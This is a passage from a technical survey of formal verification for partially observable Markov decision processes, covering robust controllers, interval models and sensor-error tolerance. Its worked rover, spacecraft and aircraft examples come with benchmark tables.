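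More computing time helps in some cases. In the 2020 experiments, a minute of unfolding raised the lower bounds for the drones to 0.84 and 0.96, and the refinement loop found the exact value of 0.67 for the smaller robot problem. For a robot problem with 892 states, however, the bounds were still 0.43 and 0.83. Bork and colleagues conclude that the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a POMDP is to verify. The largest model in the 2022 tests had about 200,000 states. Storm bounded its expected reward between 769 and 819, a gap of about 6%, and computed the lower bound in under five minutes.

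Clipping rarely improved on plain cut-offs and often took much longer, because it solves many integer programs. It did help on a problem where a robot must collect rocks at the lowest expected cost, reducing the upper bound from 38 with cut-offs alone to 20. This bound was exact because it equalled the lower bound.

PRISM and Storm both remain in use. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that PRISM uses a grid whose resolution the user can raise to refine it, while Storm can use a different resolution for each observation and builds the grid as it explores. In their 2022 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that these methods assume a fixed initial state or belief, whereas methods for MDPs can cover all states at once. For example, a proof for a rover that sets out with a working motor does not cover a rover whose motor may have broken in storage.

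### Treating the hidden state as an opponent

A robot that has to avoid other moving objects can often see its own position exactly and the others whenever they are close. Winterer, Junges and colleagues, in *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction*, used this in 2017 to avoid beliefs altogether. They merge all states with the same observation into one and turn the POMDP into a game:

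1. The robot sees the merged state and picks an action.
2. An opponent picks which of the merged states is the true one.
3. The next state is random, with the probabilities for that state and action.

The opponent always makes the worst choice for the robot, so the robot does at least as well in the POMDP as in the game. The game therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal without a collision, which is the bound needed to certify safety, and a policy that achieves it. Checking that policy in the original POMDP can give a higher, exact probability.

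The main test was a robot crossing a room in which a vacuum cleaner moves at random. On a grid of 5 by 6 cells, PRISM took 70 minutes to find a success probability of 0.9945. Solving the game took half a second and guaranteed a probability of at least 0.9785. The implied collision risk is 0.55% for PRISM and 2.15% for the game, about four times as high. PRISM ran out of memory on a 6 by 6 grid, while solving the game on a 30 by 30 grid took five minutes and guaranteed at least 0.9921.

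The game is pessimistic because the opponent can move the vacuum cleaner anywhere out of sight. In a corridor 100 cells long, the robot could meet it repeatedly, so the guarantee fell to 0.834. When Winterer and colleagues gave the game a rough record of where the vacuum cleaner could be, the guarantee rose to 0.980. The guarantee was only 0.513 for two rooms joined by a doorway the robot could not see through, but adding two cameras raised it to 0.998.

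This method is unsuitable for the rover's motor because merging states discards the information that failures are rare, and a broken motor, unlike a vacuum cleaner, never comes into view. The opponent could declare the motor broken on the first move, since this is possible whatever the light shows, and the rover would then certainly be stranded if it kept driving. The guaranteed probability of reaching base would be 0, although the true value is 0.9801.

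### Searching where the bounds are far apart

Heuristic search concentrates on beliefs that could change the answer. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) adapts a search method for discounted problems to the probability of ever reaching a goal. The adapted method keeps a lower and an upper bound on this probability for every belief. The initial lower bound comes from blind policies, which ignore all readings, like the policy of the rover that always drives on. The initial upper bound assumes that the agent can see the full state. The search then runs trials from the initial belief and updates both bounds along the way. Improving the bounds at one belief also improves them at others, so the search does not have to visit every belief.

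Without discounting, the upper bound can stop falling. Suppose the rover could also wait without changing its belief, and the upper bound on its probability of success from that belief is 1. Each update takes the highest value over all actions, and waiting leads back to the same belief, so the bound stays at 1 however many times the algorithm updates it. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting would be worth at most 0.95 after one update and 0.9025 after two, and the bound would fall until another action had the highest value.

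The algorithm solves this by periodically running value iteration over all the beliefs it has explored, starting from values that are too low, so waiting forever counts as never reaching the goal. This gives sound lower and upper bounds. Certification uses the lower bound on the highest probability of success, or the upper bound on the highest probability of failure.

If value iteration starts from below and stops too soon, its result is slightly too low, so a supposed upper bound could lie below the true value. Storm therefore solves its finite MDPs with variants of value iteration that guarantee a relative precision of one in a million.

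### POMDPs that depend on other models

Recent work also uses POMDPs as parts of larger analyses. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that helps a person put on a coat. The paper models the dressing as a POMDP because the robot cannot be sure whether the person is comfortable. The robot has to choose between dressing the person fast and dressing them slowly, which is more likely to succeed if they are not comfortable.

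The POMDP's probabilities come from other models. A continuous-time Markov chain gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds. Another Markov chain, which represents two image classifiers and a check on one of them, gives the probability of correctly recognising each state of the person. The ULTIMATE framework works out the order in which to analyse the models and calls the appropriate tools, including PRISM and Storm.

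In such a chain, engineers need to track whether each result is above or below the true value. If a POMDP's failure probability lies between 0.01 and 0.04 and feeds into a second model, they have to carry both bounds through the second analysis. Passing on only the optimistic 0.01 could make the whole system look safe when it is not.

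## Checking a controller with finite memory

Engineers who have already chosen a finite-state controller can check it without exploring beliefs. The POMDP and the controller together form an ordinary finite Markov chain, called the product Markov chain, in which each state is a pair of a true state and a memory node.

### From a controller to linear equations

Kraske and colleagues use controllers in which each node has one fixed action and each reading determines the next node. If node n has action a, the probability of moving from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s′, n′) is

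Pr((s, n) → (s′, n′)) = T(s, a, s′) × Σₒ O(s′, a, o)

The sum covers only the readings o that take the controller from n to n′. The first factor is the chance that the true state changes from s to s′, and the second is the chance that the sensor then gives one of those readings.

Let x(s, n) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the pair (s, n). It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if the pair cannot lead to an unsafe state. For every other pair,

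x(s, n) = Σ Pr((s, n) → (s′, n′)) × x(s′, n′)

where the sum runs over all pairs (s′, n′). This gives one linear equation per pair, so a POMDP with 1,000 states and a controller with 5 nodes lead to at most 5,000 equations. The zeros have to be found first. Otherwise a controller that waits forever in a safe state would produce the equation x = x, which every number satisfies.

Consider a rover that stops and calls for help at the first light. Its controller has two nodes, "drive" and "stop", and moves from the first to the second when the light comes on. It can only become stranded from pairs with the node "drive":

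| True state, with the controller in "drive" | Equation | Probability of being stranded |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves made, motor failed | The third move strands it | 1 |
| Two moves made, motor healthy | It has enough charge for any later failure | 0 |
| One move made, motor failed | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| One move made, motor healthy | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.001 |
| Start | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.00104 |

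The rover that always drives on is stranded with probability 0.0199, about 19 times as often. The equations give the lower probability exactly, while estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 96,000 simulated trips.

In the same chain, this caution also makes the controller stop a rover with a healthy motor on 14.0% of trips. The rover reaches base on only 83.3% of all trips, compared with 98.0% if it always drives on.

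Some of these stops are pointless, because stopping after the third move can no longer prevent stranding. A controller that counts its moves can ignore the third light. The rover is then just as likely to be stranded, but the controller stops a healthy rover on only 9.6% of trips, and the rover reaches base on 88.5%.

### Worst cases over intervals

If the sensor and failure probabilities are known only as intervals, the product becomes an interval Markov chain. At each pair, nature picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow:

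x(s, n) = max over allowed probabilities P of Σ P(s′, n′) × x(s′, n′)

For given values on the right-hand side, a simple procedure finds the maximum. It assigns every outcome its lower-bound probability, then gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes first, up to their upper bounds. A program repeats this for all pairs until the values converge.

How engineers set up the chain affects the result. With the wide intervals used earlier, the failure rate lies in [0.005, 0.03], the detection rate in [0.7, 0.95] and the false-alarm rate in [0.02, 0.10]. If each transition combines the motor and the light, the first move has four outcomes:

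| Outcome of the first move | Allowed probability | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Motor failed, light off | 0.00025 to 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Motor failed, light on | 0.0035 to 0.0285 | 0.0035 |
| Motor healthy, light off | 0.873 to 0.9751 | 0.9681 |
| Motor healthy, light on | 0.0194 to 0.0995 | 0.0194 |

The probabilities nature chose add up to 1, but no allowed motor and light could produce them. They imply that the motor fails with probability 0.0125 and that the light detects only 28% of failures, below the minimum of 70%. Kraske and colleagues avoid this problem with a two-step interval Markov chain. In the first step the true state changes, and in the second the reading moves the controller to its next node. Each step has its own intervals, and its probabilities must add up to 1. For the first-light controller, the worst-case probability of being stranded is 0.0113 with two steps and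 0.0114 with combined transitions. Combining the transitions is still sound, but slightly more pessimistic here.

The two-step chain covers probabilities that may change at each step. In principle, the sensor error could then be different for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the mission. Kraske and colleagues prove that letting the probabilities depend on the whole history doesn't make the worst case any worse. In a mission of unlimited length with discounted rewards, the worst-case probabilities only need to depend on the true state, the action and the controller's node. With a fixed number of steps, they also need to depend on how many steps remain. This is why the worst case can be computed in polynomial time.

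If the probabilities are unknown but fixed, checking that a requirement holds for all their possible values is NP-hard. The interval Markov chain still gives a safe bound. For the first-light rover, this bound is exact because the same three rates are the worst at every step.

The intervals affect the choice between controllers. The last two columns below use the nominal probabilities.

| Controller | Stranded, nominal | Stranded, worst case | Stops with a healthy motor | Reaches base |
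|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives on | 0.0199 | 0.0591 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Stops after two lights in a row | 0.0114 | 0.0440 | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| Stops at the first light | 0.0010 | 0.0113 | 14.0% | 83.3% |
| Stops at the first light, ignores the third reading | 0.0010 | 0.0113 | 9.6% | 88.5% |

With a safety threshold of 0.05, the controller that waits for two lights passes even in the worst case, and it rarely stops a healthy rover. With a threshold of 0.02, it passes in the nominal model but fails in the worst case, so the rover has to stop at the first light. With a threshold of 0.01, no controller in the table passes in the worst case.

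### Why fewer false alarms can mean more stranding

The worst case for the first-light rover combines the highest failure rate, the lowest detection rate and the lowest false-alarm rate. The low false-alarm rate is surprising, because fewer false alarms make the light more accurate.

This is because a false alarm ends the trip while the motor is still healthy, so the motor cannot break later and strand the rover. With the other rates at their nominal values, the probability of being stranded is 0.00099 if the false-alarm rate is 0.10 and 0.00107 if it is 0.02. The effect is small because a false alarm prevents stranding only if it stops the rover after the first move and the motor would have failed on the second.

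Combining the lowest detection rate with the highest false-alarm rate gives 0.0106, which is below the true worst case of 0.0113. An engineer who assumed that the worst light produces both rates would wrongly approve the rover if the threshold were 0.011.

Other requirements have different worst cases. The controller stops a healthy rover most often when failures are rare and false alarms are common, and it then does so on 27% of trips. A single pessimistic model therefore can't cover both requirements.

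### Searching for a robust controller

Finding a good controller is much harder than checking one. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, first fix the number of memory nodes and how the controller moves between them. They build this memory into the states of the POMDP, so they only have to find the probability of each action for each combination of node and observation.

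The unknowns in the search are the action probabilities σ and the expected rewards r from each state. If success earns a reward of 1, r gives the probabilities of success. States with the same observation must share σ. The search is difficult because r must be a valid lower bound for every choice of probabilities in the intervals, which amounts to infinitely many constraints.

Dualisation replaces these with finitely many. Suppose outcome i has value rᵢ and a probability uᵢ between aᵢ and bᵢ. Because the uᵢ add up to 1, the following holds for any number v:

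Σ uᵢrᵢ = v + Σ uᵢ(rᵢ − v) ≥ v + Σ aᵢ(rᵢ − v) − Σ bᵢ(v − rᵢ)

On the right, the first sum covers outcomes with rᵢ at or above v, and the second covers the rest. The right side does not contain the unknown probabilities, so it is a lower bound whatever their values are. By the theory of linear programming, the v that maximizes this bound gives the exact worst case.

For example, suppose the rover's motor has failed and only a light can save it from being stranded. The light comes on with probability between 0.7 and 0.95. The value is 1 if it comes on and 0 otherwise. With v = 1, the bound is 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, which is the true worst case. With v = 2, it is 2 − 0.95 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.45, which is valid but weaker. The solver can therefore choose v freely without overstating safety.

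*Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that instead lists the corners of the set of allowed probabilities. This is also exact, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successor states. For a state with 20 successors, each with a probability between 0.025 and 0.075, the set has 184,756 corners, while the dual needs only about 40 extra variables.

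The second difficulty is that the constraints multiply σ by r, and both are unknown. Linearisation approximates this product near the previous solution. If the previous values were σ̂ and r̂, then

σr ≈ σ̂r + r̂σ − σ̂r̂

Linearizing the product σr around (σ̂, r̂) gives an error of (σ − σ̂)(r − r̂). From σ̂ = 0.5 and r̂ = 0.8, a small step to σ = 0.6 and r = 0.9 gives an approximate product of 0.53, and the exact product is 0.54. A large step to σ = 1 and r = 0.3 gives 0.55 instead of 0.3, so the approximation greatly overstates the chance of success.

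A trust region keeps the steps small by limiting how far each σ and r may move from its previous value. At first, they may change by a factor of up to 2.5. Penalty variables let the solver violate some constraints at a high price, so that the linear program always has a solution. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Combine the candidate controller with the interval POMDP and compute its exact worst case in the resulting interval Markov chain.
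2. If the worst case meets the requirement, return the controller.
3. If it is better than before, accept the candidate and enlarge the trust region. Otherwise, go back to the last accepted controller and shrink the region.
4. Linearise around the accepted controller and solve the linear program to get a new candidate.

The method is sound because its first step checks each candidate exactly. The linear program's estimate of a candidate's quality may be wrong, but this only wastes a step. If the trust region becomes tiny before any candidate passes, the algorithm returns a controller that does not meet the requirement. This result does not prove that no suitable controller exists, because the search finds only local optima and depends on where it starts.

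The method also requires the probability of every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero. If engineers never saw a particular sensor mistake in testing, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability starts at 0, so they would have to raise that bound to a tiny positive number.

### Steering a spacecraft past other objects

Cubuktepe and colleagues tested their method on a spacecraft that can drift along 36 orbits without using fuel. To avoid other objects, it can switch orbits where two orbits come within 250 km of each other, but it may end up on the wrong one. The spacecraft observes its position only roughly, as one of 40 locations on each orbit. The probabilities of reaching the intended orbit and of locating the other objects correctly each lie in [0.50, 0.95]. The spacecraft must complete a cycle without a close encounter.

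| Model | Time points per orbit | Memory nodes | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 200 | 1 | 36,048 | 65,263 |
| S2 | 200 | 5 | 349,480 | 698,960 |
| S3 | 600 | 1 | 108,000 | 195,573 |
| S4 | 600 | 2 | 342,750 | 665,073 |

After 20 minutes of computing, the models with more memory or a finer time scale had produced better controllers. In an example trajectory, the spacecraft without memory switched orbits 17 times, while the one with five memory nodes switched 4 times. Memory also shortened the average trajectory from 375 steps to 188.

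They also computed controllers for the nominal model and checked them against the intervals. All of these controllers failed the requirement, and the probability of a close encounter was up to 60 percentage points higher than the nominal model predicted. Finding a robust controller took roughly ten times as long. The comparison favours the robust controllers because it measures the worst case, which they were designed for, but it shows that a good result in the nominal model gives little assurance when the intervals are this wide.

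In a second test, Cubuktepe and colleagues minimised fuel use, measured in newton-seconds (N·s). They counted a close encounter as 10,000 N·s and narrowed the intervals to [0.90, 0.95]. The expected total, including this penalty, was 178 N·s without memory and 153 N·s with five nodes. With five nodes, the probability of a close encounter was therefore at most 153 / 10,000, or about 1.5%, which it would reach only if close encounters accounted for the whole 153 N·s. For S3 and S4, numerical problems in the exact check prevented a result.

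The study does not cover a thruster that breaks completely, because its switches would succeed with probability 0, which is outside both intervals. To include this failure, engineers would have to add the thruster's condition to the state.

### Avoiding an intruder aircraft

The second study concerns an aircraft that must reach a target while staying at least 400 feet from an intruder. The model has 476,009 states and 866,889 transitions, and each step lasts one second. The aircraft can locate the intruder only to within 300 feet. Its pilot responds to advice with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90.

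The probability that the intruder accelerates in a particular direction lies in [0.2, 0.8] for version A1, [0.3, 0.7] for A2 and [0.4, 0.6] for A3. The algorithm found a controller for each version within minutes, with guaranteed success probabilities of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76 respectively.

The paper's text assigns these values to A1, A2 and A3 in that order, but the order is probably reversed. The interval for A1 contains the other two, so a controller that guaranteed 0.997 against A1 would guarantee at least as much against A3. If the value for A3 were 0.76, the search would have missed a much better controller.

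Cubuktepe and colleagues also checked the controller for A3 against A1, and its guaranteed probability of success was only 0.55. If the printed order is reversed, a controller designed for A1 guarantees 0.76 there, so planning for the wider interval raises the guarantee by 21 percentage points.

The corner-listing method of Suilen and colleagues ran out of memory on all three aircraft models and on every spacecraft model except S1, where it did slightly better than the new method. On smaller aircraft models with 18,718 states, each method found the better controller once.

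Suilen and colleagues tested their method on another aircraft model, with 175,861 states and a nominal probability of 0.95 that an observation is correct. For a required success probability of 0.93, they found a controller in 137 seconds with the nominal value, 637 seconds with the interval [0.90, 0.95] and 1,314 seconds with [0.75, 0.95]. Both intervals gave the same number of constraints, so the wider one took longer because it needed more iterations. For a required success probability of 0.97, they found a controller only with the nominal value.

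### Training against a pessimistic model

With Cubuktepe and colleagues' method, engineers have to choose the memory in advance. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, instead learn it with a recurrent neural network, which summarises the history in a list of numbers called its hidden state. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Choose one ordinary POMDP from within the intervals, compute a fairly good policy for it, and simulate that policy.
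2. Train the network to imitate the simulated choices.
3. Group similar hidden states into a small number of nodes, which turns the network into a finite-state controller.
4. Compute the controller's exact worst case in an interval Markov chain.
5. Use the result to find another POMDP within the intervals that is especially bad for this controller, and return to the first step.

The policy in the first step is approximate and the network may imitate it poorly, so a new controller can be worse than the last. The algorithm keeps the best one found in up to 50 rounds. Engineers can only estimate the network's own performance by simulation, so the guarantee comes entirely from the exact check in the fourth step.

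Galesloot and colleagues compared their algorithm with that of Cubuktepe and colleagues on four problems, measuring worst-case expected cost. In the aircraft problem, each step costs 1 and a collision adds 100. The new algorithm's median cost over 20 training runs was 103.3 with up to nine nodes, while the older method's cost was 116.0 with three nodes and 116.6 with nine. Even if the aircraft could observe the full state, the cost would be 94.2. The new algorithm also did better on two of the three grid problems, but on the third, where a robot has to intercept another, the older method did better with three nodes.

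The older method's results were worse with more memory. A controller with nine nodes can do everything that one with three can, so the problem is the method's search, which probably gets stuck in poorer local optima. The new algorithm's results hardly changed with the number of nodes, but it was slower. On the aircraft problem, its most computationally demanding version took nearly three hours, while the older method took 19 minutes with three nodes. The aircraft model also had only 13,552 states, compared with 476,009 in the earlier study.

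Choosing pessimistic models for training did not always help. On the interception problem, it reduced the median cost from 110 to 80 compared with training only on a model from the middle of the intervals. On a problem where a robot must evade a faster opponent, the cost rose slightly, from 36.6 to 38.0. Ignoring the uncertainty during training seems to do no harm on that problem.

Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, found that for some interval POMDPs, it is enough to consider a limited set of strategies for nature. Such problems are weak tests of how well an algorithm handles uncertainty, so they built three harder benchmarks for which simple assumptions about nature fail. They evaluate a given policy by solving an equivalent MDP, which works because a fixed policy leaves nature as the only player with choices to make. They also adapted two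 known upper bounds for POMDPs to show how far a policy could be from the best one.

### Learning a controller for thousands of models

Intervals are a poor fit when the unknown is a fixed fact, such as which of several parts has broken. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) handle long lists of possible models in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. Hidden-model POMDPs are also called multi-environment POMDPs.

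The algorithm alternates between finding the model on which the current controller performs worst and improving the controller on that model. Each improvement is a gradient step, which changes the controller's probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its value fastest. These steps adjust both how the controller chooses actions and how it updates its memory.

Small steps are useful for the rover whose motor may have broken in storage, because its best guarantee comes from randomly mixing two rules. If m is the probability that it stops when either light is on, rather than only when both are, it succeeds with probability 0.9975 − 0.095m when the motor is healthy and 0.81 + 0.18m when it is broken. An algorithm that always switched to the best rule for the current worst model would alternate between the two rules forever.

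The gradient method can settle on an intermediate value of m. At m = 0.5, the broken motor is the worse case, with a success probability of 0.90, and the slope is 0.18. A step of size 1 raises m to 0.68, which gives the best mixture. Another such step would overshoot to 0.86, so the steps have to shrink over time. In larger problems, the method can end in a local optimum, and the worst case may temporarily get worse, so the algorithm keeps the best controller it has found.

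Checking every model separately would take too long when there are many. Galesloot and colleagues therefore store each transition only once, even if several models share it. Suppose an obstacle is in one of three cells, and each of three models places it in a different one. Moving away from the starting cell has the same effect in all three models, but entering one of those cells brings a penalty only in the model that places the obstacle there. The verification tool PAYNT searches this compact description for the worst model.

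In this obstacle example, each controller designed for one location hit the obstacle at least once on average for some other location. The robust controller needed only two nodes, and its worst-case value corresponds to a collision probability of at most 2%.

They then tested the algorithm on six larger problems, giving each method an hour of computing time. The other methods could not handle the full lists of models, so they were trained on 10 models drawn from each list. The table shows how well the resulting controllers did in the worst model of the full list, relative to the new algorithm trained on the full list. A score above 1 means a controller did better than the new algorithm trained that way.

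| Problem | Models | Best score of the other methods | New algorithm trained on 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, smaller list | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, larger list | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Training on the full list clearly helped on the three problems with the most models. On Avoid, however, training on 10 models produced a controller that did 23% better, possibly because Avoid has about 13,000 states, the most of the six problems, so each round takes longer and the algorithm completes fewer rounds in an hour.

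The number of states remains the main limit. The problem with 131,000 models has only 737 states. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, who propose the Lexpop framework for solving POMDPs, still describe the scalability of existing solvers as limited, and even more so when one policy has to work in several POMDPs.

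## How much sensor degradation a controller can tolerate

To check a controller over intervals, engineers have to state in advance how wrong the sensor may be. But once the rover is in use, its light may dim or its wiring may corrode, and nobody knows by how much. Engineers may therefore want to find out how wrong the sensor can become before the controller no longer meets its requirement. Kraske and colleagues call this the policy observation robustness problem and solve it with an algorithm called Robust Interval Search.

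Researchers have asked similar questions about other kinds of model. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021) defines a controller's tolerance as the set of all perturbations under which the system still has a desired property. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) looks for the smallest deviation that makes a learned controller violate its specification. This is a form of falsification, so the search may miss a smaller deviation that also causes a violation. Robust Interval Search instead returns a deviation at which no violation exists.

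### One number for the whole table

Let O₀ be the nominal observation model and δ a number between 0 and 1. Kraske and colleagues consider every table O that meets four conditions:

- Each entry of O differs from the same entry of O₀ by at most δ.
- The reading probabilities for each state and action add up to 1.
- Entries that are 0 in O₀ stay 0.
- Entries that are positive in O₀ stay at or above a small number ε, which the user chooses and which may be 0.

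If V(O) is the controller's value under table O, and Δ is the largest acceptable loss of value, the problem is to find the largest δ for which

V(O₀) − V(O) ≤ Δ for every such table O.

Suppose the rover that stops at the first light must have at most a 0.005 probability of being stranded. Its value, the probability of not being stranded, is 0.99896 in the nominal model, so Δ = 0.99896 − 0.995 = 0.00396. All entries may deviate at once. For example, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0, the detection rate can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1 and the false-alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 0.15.

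Every table allowed by a small δ is also allowed by a larger δ. Increasing δ therefore only adds to nature's choices, so the worst-case value never rises. There is thus a single cut-off, which bisection can find. The algorithm first tests δ = 1. If that test fails, it tests the midpoint between 0 and 1, keeps the half that contains the cut-off, and repeats.

For the rover, let m be the highest miss rate that δ allows, which is 0.1 + δ. Once δ is at least 0.05, the worst false-alarm rate is 0, because a false alarm can only prevent stranding. The worst-case probability of being stranded is then

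0.0099m + 0.01m²

The first term covers a motor that fails at move 2, so the light has only one chance to show the failure. The second covers a motor that fails at move 1, so the light must miss the failure twice for it to go undetected.

| δ tested | Highest miss rate | Worst-case stranding | At most 0.005? | Cut-off lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0095 | No | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0047 | Yes | 0.25 and 0.5 |
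| 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.0070 | No | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.4125 | 0.0058 | No | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

The cut-off is δ = 0.268, so the detection rate may fall from 0.9 to 0.632. About 24 halvings locate the cut-off to within one ten-millionth, the precision used in most of Kraske and colleagues' experiments. The algorithm returns the lower end of the last interval, a value that has passed the test. If a midpoint meets the limit exactly, the algorithm continues upwards, because a larger δ might meet the limit too, whereas ordinary bisection would stop.

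Engineers can compare the result with what they know about the sensor. In the earlier tests on 100 failed motors, the lower end of the confidence interval for the detection rate was 0.824, only 0.076 below the nominal value. A change in conditions can reduce a sensor's accuracy by much more. TaxiNet's heading accuracy, for example, was 37 percentage points lower on Watson and colleagues' dark images than on their bright ones.

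### Separating movement from observation

Testing a value of δ requires computing the worst case over all allowed tables. As with the wide intervals earlier, a plain product chain can overstate this worst case, because it allows reading probabilities that do not add up to 1 for a given true state.

The rover that stops after two lights in a row shows what can go wrong, even if its failure rate is exactly 0.01. With δ = 0.1, its first move has these outcomes in a plain product chain:

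| Outcome | Allowed probability | Nature's choice | Implied probability of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor failed, light off | 0 to 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Motor failed, light on | 0.008 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Motor healthy, light off | 0.8415 to 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Motor healthy, light on | 0 to 0.1485 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities nature chooses add up to 1 overall, but the probabilities of the two readings given a failed motor add up to 1.2. This in effect raises the failure rate to 0.012, which the model does not allow.

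The two-step interval Markov chain splits each move in half. A state now consists of the true state s, the memory node n and a marker that is 0 before the movement and 1 before the reading:

1. From (s, n, 0), the chain moves to (s′, n, 1) with the exact probability T(s, a, s′), where a is the action in node n.
2. From (s′, n, 1), it moves to (s′, n′, 0) with the probability of a reading that takes the controller from n to n′. Only these probabilities are intervals.

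The probabilities in each half-step must separately sum to 1, so nature can no longer change the failure rate. The new chain has about twice as many states and takes twice as many steps. Rewards count only in the first half-step, and a discount factor of γ per step becomes √γ per half-step.

The choice of chain can make a large difference to the tolerance. If the two-light rover's probability of being stranded must be at most 0.015, the two-step chain gives a tolerance of δ = 0.20, while the plain chain gives only about 0.08. Both answers are safe, but engineers who used the plain chain might replace a light that was still good enough. With the same limit, the rover that stops at the first light tolerates δ = 0.73.

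### Why errors need to depend only on the memory node

The worst case is the same whether nature chooses a different table after every history or one for each memory node at each step. Using memory nodes saves a lot of computation, because ten readings of the light have 1,024 possible histories, while the two-light controller has only three nodes, including the one in which it stops.

Kraske and colleagues' proof works backwards from the end of the mission. At the last step no further reading matters, so the value depends only on the true state and on the action, which the node determines. Suppose that with k steps left, the worst-case value is the same for all histories that lead to the same node. One step earlier, nature can choose from the same range of probabilities after any two histories that share a node, and each reading takes the controller to the same next node. Nature's best choice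 and the worst-case value are therefore the same after both histories. Repeating this argument extends the result to a mission of any fixed length.

For missions of unlimited length, the proof relies on discounting. Each additional step changes the result by less, so the calculations by histories and by nodes converge to the same value. A linear program can find each worst case when nodes replace histories. Bisection repeats this step only a modest number of times, so the whole search takes polynomial time.

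### Fixed errors take longer to check

If the errors are unknown but fixed, the probability of a reading must be the same in every node with the same action. This constraint is the only source of the extra difficulty. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves that a plain interval Markov chain gives the same bounds on the probability of reaching a state whether its transition probabilities stay fixed or can change at every step.

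Kraske and colleagues express the sharing with a parametric Markov chain, which has a symbol for each unknown probability and repeats it wherever that probability applies. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) explain in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* that deciding whether some values of the symbols achieve a required probability is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root. The best general bound for the fixed version is exponential in the number of parameters.

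The model checker Storm uses parameter lifting, which gives each state its own copy of a shared parameter and computes the worst case with each copy at one end of its range. If the result is too pessimistic, Storm splits the range and checks each part separately, which limits how far the copies can differ.

In the sand example, the rover gets stuck with probability at most 0.103 if the error of the texture reading can take any value from 0.01 to 0.11 in each node. Splitting this range in the middle lowers the bound to 0.101, and splitting the upper half again lowers it to 0.0993. Two splits are therefore enough to prove that the probability stays below 0.1 when the error is fixed. The number of parts grows quickly with the number of parameters, and halving the range of each of 15 parameters gives 32,768 parts. Jansen and his co-authors recommend lifting for at most about 15 parameters, or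 for models in which the sharing has little influence.

Engineers can also use the faster method for changing errors when the errors are fixed, but it gives a lower tolerance. In the sand example, with an acceptable loss of 10% of the value, the tolerance is 0.1006 for changing errors, about 7% below the 0.1078 for fixed ones.

### Benchmarks and running times

Kraske and colleagues tested the version with changing errors on three standard planning problems. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent listens before choosing which door to open. In RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks; the test used three rocks on a 5-by-5 grid. In the third, a carer decides whether to feed a baby based on its crying.

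| Acceptable loss of value | δ for Tiger | δ for RockSample | δ for the baby problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 | 0.0268 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 | 0.1405 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 1 | 0.2622 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 | 0.4980 |

The Tiger controller loses 5% of its value if its listening accuracy is off by only a third of a percentage point. The RockSample controller never loses more than 35% of its value, however bad its sensor gets, so it tolerates any sensor error if the acceptable loss is above 35%.

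To check these results, they drew at least 100,000 random tables for each case from the extremes that δ allows. None lost more than the acceptable amount. In each case, the worst table's loss came very close to that amount or, where even the worst sensor could not cause that much loss, to the largest possible loss. The same was true of tables with fixed errors, so the faster method was hardly pessimistic on these problems.

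The running times differ far more:

| Problem | States in the POMDP | Time, changing errors | Time, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 by 5 | 801 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| RockSample, 7 by 7 | 6,273 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| RockSample, 8 by 8 | 16,385 | 1,844 s | Not reported |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 0.013 s | Out of memory |

The largest problem had a two-step chain with 1.5 million states. For fixed errors, the number of parameters that affect the result matters more than the number of states. The 7 by 7 RockSample problem had 43,008 parameters, but only two affected the result. The six-step Tiger problem had ten parameters that affected the result, and it exceeded the 23 GB of memory available. The comparison is rough for RockSample, because the runs with fixed errors covered only 35 steps without discounting, and their times include only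 Storm's own computation.

The programs also only approximate the worst case, so the loss of value can exceed the acceptable amount, by about one ten-millionth in most runs. Engineers who need a strict guarantee can set a slightly tighter limit.

### Navigation, cancer tests and factory inspection

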